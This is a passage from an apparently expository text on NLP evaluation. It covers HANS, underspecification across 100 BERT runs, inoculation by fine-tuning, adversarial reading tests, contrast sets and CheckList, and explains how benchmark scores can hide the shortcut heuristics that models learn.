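McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order. ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN also receives a diagram of each sentence's grammar. BERT, which Google released in 2018, had already learned from a large body of general text by predicting missing words before McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

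| Model | MultiNLI test | HANS items where the rule is right | Word overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The scores near zero are more informative than scores near 50% would have been. A model guessing at random would get about half of the sentences right. These models gave the same wrong answer almost every time, as a model following the rules would.

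The near-perfect scores on the other half of HANS are no evidence of competence, because a model using the shortcuts that HANS exposes would also get those items right. A program that answered "implied" to everything would score 100%. SPINN did slightly worse than the other models on this half, and McCoy and colleagues attribute its lower score on the constituent items to weaker reliance on one shortcut, accepting every clause of a premise as true.

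An overall HANS score hides this split. BERT's six results average about 55%, which makes it look as if the model mostly guesses. Anyone using HANS needs separate scores for the two halves.

BERT's detailed results are also uneven. It got 0% on items that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It got 39% on items that pair a sentence like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with one like "The actor saw the doctor". Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", about half the time BERT correctly classified "The doctor resigned" as not following. But it always wrongly classified "The lawyer danced" as following. The partial success suggests that BERT had learned something about the words that follow "if", but not what a conditional sentence means.

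Some of the sentences are awkward, so McCoy and colleagues also tested people. Three linguists who didn't know about the project averaged 97%. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, even after the researchers discarded 105 of 200 participants for getting a simple control item wrong. Workers from the same marketplace had scored 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on items where the hypothesis followed (75%) and items where it did not (77%), so the three rules don't explain their mistakes.

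The failures could have come from the models' design or from their training data. DA could not tell the swapped sentences apart, because it represents two sentences with the same words identically. But other research had shown that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information, but that training on MultiNLI had not taught it how to use that information for inference. When they retrained the models on HANS-like examples, most of the scores rose sharply, which supports this explanation.

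### One hundred versions of BERT

The 0% on swapped sentences came from one trained copy of BERT. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times to find out whether other copies would do the same. The runs all used the same pretrained model and data, and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small final component that chooses the label.

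On the standard test, the 100 models were almost interchangeable. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the items on average. Of the 9,815 items, all 100 models got 6,526 right and 526 wrong. (The researchers used MultiNLI's development portion as the test, because the labels of the official test set are not public.)

On the swapped sentences in HANS, the same models scored from 0.0% to 66.2%, averaging 19%. On another type of item, where a phrase such as "behind the manager" separates the subject from its verb, their scores ranged from 4% to 76%. A researcher who had trained only one of these models could have reported that BERT cannot tell subjects from objects, or that it does somewhat better than chance, depending on which one it was.

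Luck made little difference on passive items, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers." None of the 100 models scored above 4% on these items, so the original conclusion holds for all of them there.

The standard test could not have revealed the differences because it contains very few of the relevant sentences. The 261 training pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule make up 0.07% of MultiNLI. At that rate, 9,815 test items would include six or seven such pairs. A model that followed the rule and an otherwise identical model that handled those pairs correctly would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the 100 scores spanned a range more than ten times as large.

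### Why equal scores can hide different rules

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process "underspecified" if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Arbitrary details, such as the order of the training examples, then determine which of these models it produces.

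One of their illustrations comes from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. At the start, when nearly everyone can still catch it, the number of infections grows at the rate

β − 1/D

Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D individually. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found fitted models whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

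A model can do well on the standard NLI test by using either the word-overlap rule or a proper grasp of word order, because both give the right answers on ordinary sentence pairs. They give different answers only on sentences like those in HANS.

Underspecification is different from an artifact that raises the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite an image classifier for skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the test images too, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower. When an artifact raises the score like this, all training runs should tend to rely on it. When a process is underspecified, a model with a sound rule could score just as well, but nothing in the training favours that rule. The wide spread among the 100 BERT models points to underspecification, while their uniform failure on passives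 suggests that something in the data or in BERT itself pushed every run the same way.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS experiment with a larger version of BERT. They also varied the earlier stage of training, building five models from scratch on general text and fine-tuning each 20 times. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main MultiNLI test, but their ranking on that test was almost unrelated to their ranking on HANS (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). The random choices made in the first stage also affected the HANS scores, even after identical fine-tuning.

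They also ran the models on eleven other NLI challenge tests involving misspellings, antonyms, numerical reasoning and other difficulties. HANS scores correlated only weakly with scores on these tests, no more strongly than about 0.2. Choosing the model that does best on one challenge set is therefore a poor way to find one that does well on another.

The same thing happened on a task that required working out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a challenge-set result describes one trained model, so claims about a type of model require results from several training runs.

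In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) later looked for differences inside the 100 original BERT models. They took the ten that did best on the HANS items where word overlap gives the wrong answer, and the ten that did worst. Even the best ten got only about half of these items right. BERT processes text in a series of layers, so the researchers joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another and tested the hybrid on ordinary MultiNLI items. Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy, wherever the join was. Joining models from different groups did no harm at early layers either, but accuracy dropped when the join was in roughly the last quarter of the network. This suggests that the two groups processed sentences in similar ways until near the end and diverged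 in how they used the results.

### An argument test that word cues could pass

HANS tests for rules that its designers had guessed in advance. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) instead started from a suspiciously high score on a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements connects them. For example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right choice is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

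To choose correctly, a reader has to know what a search engine is and how choice relates to monopoly. After training on only 1,210 examples of the task, BERT nevertheless reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average for people without training in the task.

Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a strong clue. It appeared in exactly one of the two statements in 64% of the items, and choosing that statement was right in 61% of those items. Other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", were weaker clues. BERT still got 71% in its best run on a partial-input baseline, where it was trained on the two statements without the claim or the reason.

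They accounted for the other six points by adding back the reason, which raised the best score by four points, and the claim, which raised it by two. This arithmetic is unreliable because it compares the best of 20 runs in each condition. The medians don't add up in the same way. The median was 67.5% with the two statements alone, and it fell to 57.4% when BERT also had the reason.

A balanced version of the test gave better evidence. For each item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim reversed. When the claim became "Google is a harmful monopoly", the statement that had been wrong became the right one. Each statement was then right once and wrong once, so word cues no longer helped, as with the paired Winograd schemas. BERT's average accuracy fell to 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

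Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes these models, which had no measurable ability once the cues were useless. The result doesn't show that BERT could not have learned the task from more or better data. Balancing the items also didn't remove every possible shortcut. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on items with reversed claims, it did better than chance again, which they attributed to clues in the combinations of claims and statements.

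### Where newer models stand

These experiments are old, and most of them tested BERT, a model from 2018, but their results still hold for that model. In *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts automatically, BERT with ordinary training on MultiNLI scored 84.6% on the standard test and 52.4% on HANS. On the items where word overlap gives the wrong answer, it averaged 9.5%, again with large differences between runs.

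Large language models learn from far more varied text than earlier models did, and people usually give them the task in a prompt instead of fine-tuning them on MultiNLI. Size alone did not solve the problem at first. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with 530 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as the larger BERT. The model scored near chance on HANS when the prompt contained only the question, but improved greatly when the prompt included solved examples.

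The Llama 3.1 and Mistral models in *Lost in Inference* showed the same pattern in 2024. They did poorly on HANS without solved examples and much better with even one, and the gains levelled off at about ten. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since a check of the training data for two similar models found almost no text from HANS. But the examples came from the same datasets as the test items, so the HANS examples can show a model what HANS is meant to test, which is whether it recognises that a hypothesis may reuse the premise's words without following from it.

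In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o without giving it any examples. It got 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS, where their own BERT models averaged 52%, crowdworkers got 76% and linguists got 97%. The overall HANS score doesn't show how GPT-4o did on the half that matters, where the shortcuts fail. It got 64% of that half right if it made no mistakes on the other half, and 82% if its mistakes were evenly spread.

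Min and colleagues then raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87% by adding a formal outline of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, but its MultiNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The HANS gain came from a new bias rather than better understanding. The outlines exaggerated small differences in wording, so GPT-4o answered "not implied" more often. That helps on HANS, where many pairs look alike but differ in meaning, and hurts on ordinary pairs that say the same thing in different words.

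HANS scores for large models are scarce because NLI tests are no longer popular. Of the major model releases that *Lost in Inference* reviewed in 2024, only GPT-3's reported an NLI result. Newer challenge sets cover related questions in other forms. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and asked 9,720 questions about who did what. Half of the sentences describe likely events, while the rest use the same structure to describe unlikely ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter.

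Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 without extended reasoning. Accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. With one or two nested clauses, the models did about equally well on likely and unlikely events. With three or more, they did better on likely events, and the average gap grew to more than nine points. The researchers infer that the models relied on what usually happens when the grammar became too hard to follow. Versions of the models that reasoned at length before answering were more accurate, although their written reasoning still sometimes followed the plausible reading instead of the grammatical one.

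The inference is reasonable, but the two halves differ in both vocabulary and plausibility. The unlikely sentences use verbs such as "echolocated" and "trumpeted at", which may be harder to keep track of for reasons other than implausibility. HANS avoided this problem by using the same ordinary verbs in most of its items. Much stronger models have since replaced all three in the study, so its scores don't show how current models handle such sentences.

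## Experiments that control what the model has learned from

A model may fail on HANS because it is unable to handle the sentences, or because its training data lacked examples from which it could learn to do so. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the score alone, but they can change the training data and see whether the score changes too. In such experiments, some models have learned to pass tests without the ability the tests were meant to measure, and others have gone from failing to passing after as few as a hundred extra examples.

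### Artifacts that partial-input baselines miss

Feng and colleagues built datasets with known artifacts by inserting the artifacts themselves. In the simplest, they made three copies of each SNLI item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, because every hypothesis appears once with each label. A model that also receives the premise can score 100% by using the label name alone.

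A premise-only baseline would expose this trick immediately, so Feng and colleagues also designed a version that splits the label between the two sentences. The premise contains one of the code words A, C and E, and the hypothesis contains one of the code words B, D and F. The two together determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Implied | Neutral | Contradiction |
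| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Implied | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Implied |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label. If the original sentences stay around the code words, a hypothesis-only model can still use SNLI's old artifacts, but not the codes. In the most extreme version, where the nine code pairs are the whole dataset, any partial-input baseline stays at chance, while a full-input model can score 100% by memorising nine combinations.

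The nine-pair dataset also meets Gardner, Merrill and colleagues' strict standard for a competency problem, because no single word carries any information about the label, but solving it takes no competence in language.

To find out whether real data contain artifacts of this kind, Feng and colleagues added the last noun of each SNLI premise to the input of a hypothesis-only BERT model. Accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the "hard" items, those the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. With the full premise, BERT got 88.28%.

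One of those items pairs "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" with "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model answered "implied", but when the word "camera" was added to its input, it correctly answered "contradiction". The researchers looked up the training examples that the model represented most similarly. These were captions about crying boys before the word was added, but afterward most were captions about children smiling at a camera, each paired with a hypothesis about a child crying. People in captions who face a camera tend to be smiling, so "camera" in the premise and "crying" in the hypothesis together suggest a contradiction.

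Feng and colleagues call the extra noun an artifact because it looks useless to a person. That is convincing for "camera", but less so for "train", their other example. That noun came from a premise about a toy train and helped the model accept "A boy is playing with toys", a guess a person might also make. Some of the 4.5 points may therefore come from legitimate clues.

A high score from a partial-input baseline is informative, but a low score doesn't rule out artifacts like the code words. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, had this problem. Its wrong answers were selected to fool a group of partial-input and other simple models, but BERT, which saw the full input, solved the dataset easily.

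### Whether full-input models use the artifacts

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) asked whether models given both the premise and the hypothesis take the same shortcuts as models given only the hypothesis. Without the premise, a model has to rely on clues in the hypothesis, but with both sentences it may learn to compare them.

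They tested this on 300 SNLI items that a simple model had got right, either a hypothesis-only model or one that used only words and short phrases. They rewrote each premise so that the right answer changed. For example, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, which made "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true instead of false. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had been trained on ordinary SNLI data, artifacts included. It got 76% to 90% of the rewritten items right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% for the change from neutral to implied.

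Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong baseline is a warning, but not proof, that a model might be ignoring the premise. Their results support this, though the 42% suggests that some of the artifacts still influenced the model.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen item. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model that had answered "implied" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". Across ten datasets covering NLI and three other tasks, whether models relied on partial-input clues depended mainly on the dataset. Giving GPT-3 more solved examples to learn from in its prompt improved its accuracy on the ordinary test but made it less likely to change its answer when part of the input changed.

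### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) developed a way to investigate why a model fails a challenge set, which they describe in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They wanted to distinguish a weakness in the model from a gap in its training data. The name comes from vaccination, because the model gets a small dose of the material that defeated it. The procedure has three steps:

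1. Train a model on the original dataset, then score it on both the original test set and the challenge set.
2. Fine-tune it on a small number of challenge items, up to 1,000, and stop when its accuracy on held-out original data no longer improves.
3. Score it again on the original test set and on challenge items that it has not seen.

Liu and colleagues describe three possible outcomes. If the model now does well on both tests, the original training data probably lacked examples of the right kind. If neither score changes, they blame the model. If the score on the original test falls, the cause is less clear. The challenge items may conflict with the original data, for instance because only one of the two sets contains a particular artifact.

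They applied the method to Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test, and to five of the six "stress tests" that Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. Naik and colleagues sorted a strong NLI model's errors by likely cause, then wrote programs to generate items that should provoke the same errors. Most of the programs alter MultiNLI items without changing the right answer.

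| Challenge set | How its items differ from ordinary ones | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Gap almost closed, original score kept |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Gap almost closed, original score kept |
| Spelling errors | One misspelled word in the hypothesis | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change in either score |
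| Numerical reasoning | New sentence pairs about quantities | Gap closed, original score fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence added to the paragraph | Most of the gap closed, original score fell |

The NLI models were ESIM and DA, two of the four that had failed on HANS. Training ESIM on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, closed more than 90% of the gap on word overlap and on negation. The original failure probably did not reveal a deep inability, since so little training could repair it.

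The repair may also be limited to the phrases used in training. Naik and colleagues had tried something similar with an older kind of neural network, which scored 51.4% on the negation test. They retrained it on MultiNLI plus a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" attached. Its score on the negation test rose to 68.9%, close to its 70.2% on ordinary items. When they replaced the added phrase with "green is not red", the score fell to 49.0%. The model had learned to disregard one particular phrase, whereas people disregard any irrelevant remark of this kind without practice. Liu and colleagues used the same added phrases for inoculation and for testing, so their models could also have learned to disregard only those phrases.

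An unchanged score is also hard to interpret. On spelling errors, even a version of ESIM that read words letter by letter failed to adapt, which suggests a real limitation. But a model that learns nothing from 1,000 examples might still learn from 10,000. On length mismatch, ESIM had little room to improve because its original score was only 2.5% below its score on ordinary items.

### A numerical test that needs no arithmetic

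The numerical reasoning test contains 7,596 pairs, divided equally among the three labels. Naik and colleagues took sentences from algebra problems, such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags". Their program wrote an implied hypothesis by changing one number and putting "more than" or "less than" in front of it, so that Tim had "less than 750 pounds". Swapping the original sentence with this hypothesis produced a neutral pair. The program wrote a contradiction by changing a number without adding a phrase, or by adding a phrase without changing the number.

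All six of the models they tested scored below 33%, the level of random guessing. After inoculation, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and DA did so with 750. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn to reason about quantities from so few examples, so they looked for an easier way to pass. They found three rules that depend only on where "more than" or "less than" occurs:

| Where the phrase occurs | Answer the rule gives | Pairs | Right answers |
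|---|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | Contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| In the hypothesis | Neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only in the premise | Implied | 3,697 | 2,466 |

The rules get 6,233 pairs right, or 82%, without looking at a single number. (By Naik and colleagues' account, the phrase should be in the premise of the neutral pairs and the hypothesis of the implied ones. The rules work equally well with the two sentences swapped.)

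That is enough to explain the whole result. To close the gap, a model only has to do as well on the challenge set as on MultiNLI, where ESIM scored 77% and DA 72% in the HANS experiments. Liu and colleagues did not show that their models used these rules. But a program that can't compare two numbers would also have passed, so passing isn't evidence that the models can compare numbers.

Human checks had not caught the problem. Naik and colleagues showed 100 items to three annotators, and at least two annotators agreed with the label on 91 and found the reasoning trivial on 98. As with SNLI, most individual items were sound, and the pattern was visible only across the whole set.

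Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) ran a more demanding version of the experiment in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, then fine-tuned it on numerical items generated from templates. After about 10,000 examples, BERT seemed to have learned the task. By the logic of inoculation, this would mean that BERT originally failed because of a gap in MultiNLI.

They next trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new items within that range, but on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 it stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples, and more training no longer seemed to help. Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT had mostly memorised which number in a pair was larger. This is plausible, because 20 numbers can form only 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples would show each pair about 50 times.

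The same method gave a better result for a point of grammar, the equivalence of sentences like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". Before the extra training, BERT accepted almost every hypothesis of this type and got only 2% of the contradictions right. With 4,000 examples, that figure rose to about 90%. BERT also did nearly as well with verbs that had not appeared in the extra training, which memorising sentences can't explain. It did less well when trained on simple sentences and tested on complex ones. On ordinary tests alone, both skills would have looked like successes, because only the tests outside the training range showed a difference between them.

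### Learning to ignore the last sentence

SQuAD is a reading test with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) made the test harder by adding to the end of each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer is John Elway, but after Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", one model answered "Jeff Dean".

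A program drafted these sentences by changing names, numbers and other words in the question and inserting a stock fake answer. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar. The average F1 score of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36. F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the right one.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model called BiDAF on 400 such items. This closed more than 60% of the gap, but the model's score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 7%. They suspected that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence of each passage, since the misleading sentence always came last.

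Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with a machine-written misleading sentence added to a copy of each training paragraph, and its F1 score on the adversarial items rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the misleading sentence to the front of the paragraph in the test and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2, and a model without the added training sentences scored 34.3. Nearly all of the improvement had depended on where the misleading sentence appeared and which fake answer it contained.

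Results with a newer model were better. In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) inoculated a small version of ELECTRA, a relative of BERT. With 700 randomly chosen items, its F1 score on Adversarial SQuAD rose by 10.3 points, from 71.0 to 81.3. When they shuffled the sentences in each paragraph, so that the misleading one could be anywhere, the gain was 4.9 points. With 500 items chosen because the model's answers to them had varied most during training, the gains were 12.4 points with the sentences in their usual order and 7.0 with them shuffled.

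About half of the improvement remained after the shuffling, so the model had learned more than just to skip the last sentence. But this is a weaker check than Jia and Liang's, because the shuffled paragraphs still contained the same fake answers. The inoculation items also came from the challenge set used for scoring, so the model may have memorized some of the answers.

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) also found a loss on the original test, in a form of NLI where the premise is a table of facts from Wikipedia. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, they inoculated a large RoBERTa model with 100 items whose hypotheses they had altered. Its accuracy on altered items with a changed label rose from 51% to 58%, but its accuracy on the original test fell from 75% to 67%. They suspect that the model had been using artifacts in the original data that didn't work on the altered items. If so,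 part of the lost accuracy was never evidence of competence, because those artifacts also help on the original test.

### Retraining on HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues used far more new examples. They added 30,000 sentence pairs to the MultiNLI training data, 1,000 from each of the 30 HANS templates, and retrained their four models. BERT and ESIM now got essentially every HANS item right, and their MultiNLI scores rose slightly. SPINN got at least 90% in every category. DA, which ignores word order, still got only 26% of the items where the word-overlap rule fails. DA had therefore failed because of its design, whereas BERT had failed because its training data lacked suitable examples.

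The high scores could still have come from memorising the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues ran the experiment five more times, leaving out six different templates each time and then testing the models on those six. The table gives some of BERT's results as percentages of correct answers.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer | Before retraining | After retraining without this template |
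|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | Not implied | 0 | 100 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | Not implied | 8 | 84 |
| Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. | The lawyers advised the manager. | Implied | 100 | 96 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | Not implied | 50 | 100 |
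| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | Implied | 100 | 3 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | Not implied | 0 | 0 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Implied | 100 | 0 |

The results for passive sentences, in the last two rows, are the clearest failures. When McCoy and colleagues left out the implied passives, the training data still contained passives with the answer "not implied", and BERT gave that answer to all the implied ones. When they left out the passives that are not implied, it made the opposite mistake. In both cases it seems to have learned one answer for every passive sentence. Before the retraining, BERT had answered some passives correctly, though probably for the wrong reason, and it now got them wrong because it had learned another shortcut.

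The "unless" and "because" rows come from a single run that left out both templates. BERT scored 100% on "unless" but 3% on "because", so it was probably rejecting almost every clause that followed a word of this kind. Its score on "unless" therefore does not show that it had learned the word's meaning.

BERT did much better with adverbs. In one run that left out both the "probably" and the "certainly" templates, it still scored 84% on the first and 96% on the second, which it could not have done by always giving the same answer. McCoy and colleagues think BERT had learned from the other examples not to assume that a premise entails each of its clauses, and so relied on what it already knew about the adverbs.

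They also tested BERT on another group's dataset of comparisons. In one item, simplified here, the model must decide whether "The cat is not more nasty than the dog" implies "The dog is not more nasty than the cat". It doesn't, although the two sentences contain the same words. HANS contains no comparisons and uses a different vocabulary. After BERT was retrained with the full set of HANS-like examples, its accuracy on short items of this kind rose from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

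This is the best evidence in these experiments that the retraining taught BERT something general. Memorised templates can't explain an improvement on a construction that BERT had not practised, and neither can a general shift towards answering "not implied", because BERT still got 100% of the implied items right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the short items improved more because most HANS sentences are short. If so, how well BERT handled word order still depended on how closely a sentence resembled its training examples.

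## Tests built around single examples and single skills

The retraining experiments showed that a model can pass a challenge set by learning the quirks of its templates. Researchers have tried to make this harder. Some add close variants of each test item that have different answers. Others test one skill in several ways, or pay people to look for mistakes in a running model.

### Contrast sets

To make a contrast set, an expert edits a test item called the pivot. The edits change little of the wording, so an artifact in the pivot usually remains in the variants, where it suggests the wrong answer.

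Gardner and colleagues define the idea in terms of a decision boundary, by which they mean the correct division of all possible inputs into labelled regions. The local decision boundary around a pivot x is the part of that division close to x:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here x′ is another input and y′ is its right answer. The function d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the largest distance that counts as close. A contrast set is any sample from this collection. Contrast consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the pivot.

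In practice, there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two sentences, so Gardner and colleagues let experts judge what counts as close and which nearby inputs to write. They recommend leaving this to the dataset's creators, who know what it was meant to test. They also recommend that the creators avoid looking at a model's answers as they write, so that the variants don't reflect one model's quirks.

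One of their examples concerns parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". They changed the ending to get "They demanded talks with great urgency", where "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded". A parser that uses only the words "demanded talks with" will give the same answer for both sentences and get one of them wrong.

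Gardner and colleagues made 150 such pairs and tested a parser that had scored 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark. It got 97 of the original sentences right (64.7%) and 69 of the altered ones (46.0%), but it got both sentences right in only 26 pairs (17.3%). In 114 pairs it got exactly one sentence right, as a parser that ignored the end of the phrase would. Gardner and colleagues say the parser was "almost always unable" to change its answer to suit the phrase, which is a little strong, since the other 36 pairs suggest that it sometimes did.

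They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested each with a model at or near the state of the art in 2020. The scores are percentages, but the scoring rule varies by dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Variants | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
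| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | What does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on who a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
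| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The variants might be harder than the originals. To check, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, using variants that colleagues had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. The models' scores fell further on all four, but on Quoref the human drop was almost half the model's 15.1-point drop, so added difficulty probably explains some of it.

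Gardner and colleagues estimate that 1,000 variants take about a person-week to create. Most took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand, but some datasets took much longer. The parsing variants took 10 to 15 minutes each because the annotator had to find a suitable sentence, rewrite it and redo its grammatical analysis. The film reviews took about 70 hours for 588 items.

### How to read a consistency score

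Consistency is lower than accuracy partly because it requires a model to get every item in a set right. If a model gets each item right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the items in a set of four right only 66% of the time (0.9^4). A fair comparison is therefore between the model's measured consistency and the consistency expected from its accuracy if its errors were independent.

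On IMDb, where each set has two items, independent errors would give a consistency of 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%. The actual consistency was 77.8%, so it adds almost no information beyond the two accuracy scores. For the parser, independent errors would give 30%, well above the actual 17.3%. That shortfall is evidence of a shortcut, because a model that gives the same answer to both sentences will get one right and the other wrong.

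BoolQ shows the opposite pattern. Its sets average nearly five variants, so independent errors would give a consistency of roughly 17%. The model reached 59.0% because its mistakes were concentrated in some of the sets, perhaps because some paragraphs were harder than others. People would not reach 100% consistency either. At the accuracy Gardner and colleagues achieved on IMDb, independent errors would give a consistency of about 89%.

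Gardner and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on how well a model agrees with the correct boundary. A model that is right about every input near a pivot must also be right about the few the expert wrote. So if the labels are correct, the percentage of pivots around which the model is always right cannot exceed its consistency. On IMDb, BERT was right throughout the neighbourhood of at most 77.8% of the reviews, and the true figure could be far lower. Writing more variants can lower this bound but never raise it. This is the basis for their remark about negative predictive power.

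For example, a parser could get the pair about talks right with a crude rule that attaches the phrase to "talks" if the phrase ends in a plural noun and to "demanded" otherwise. "They demanded talks with management" would expose the rule, but only if someone thought to include it. The pivots also come from the original test set, so kinds of sentence missing there are likely to be missing from the contrast sets too.

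### CheckList

Contrast sets test slightly changed versions of particular examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method adapted from software testing that starts instead from a list of skills. The tester draws a grid with a row for each skill and a column for each type of test, then tries to fill in the cells. The suggested skills include vocabulary, negation, the order of events, working out who did what to whom, and handling typing errors.

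There are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items with known answers, usually generated from a template. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the model's answer. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The last two don't need labelled data, because they compare the model's answers before and after the change.

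Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate all three with tests they ran in late 2019 on Google's commercial sentiment analysis service, which judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

| Type of test | Skill | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Negation | "I didn't love the food" should be negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Handling names | Changing a place name in a tweet should not change the answer | 20.8% |
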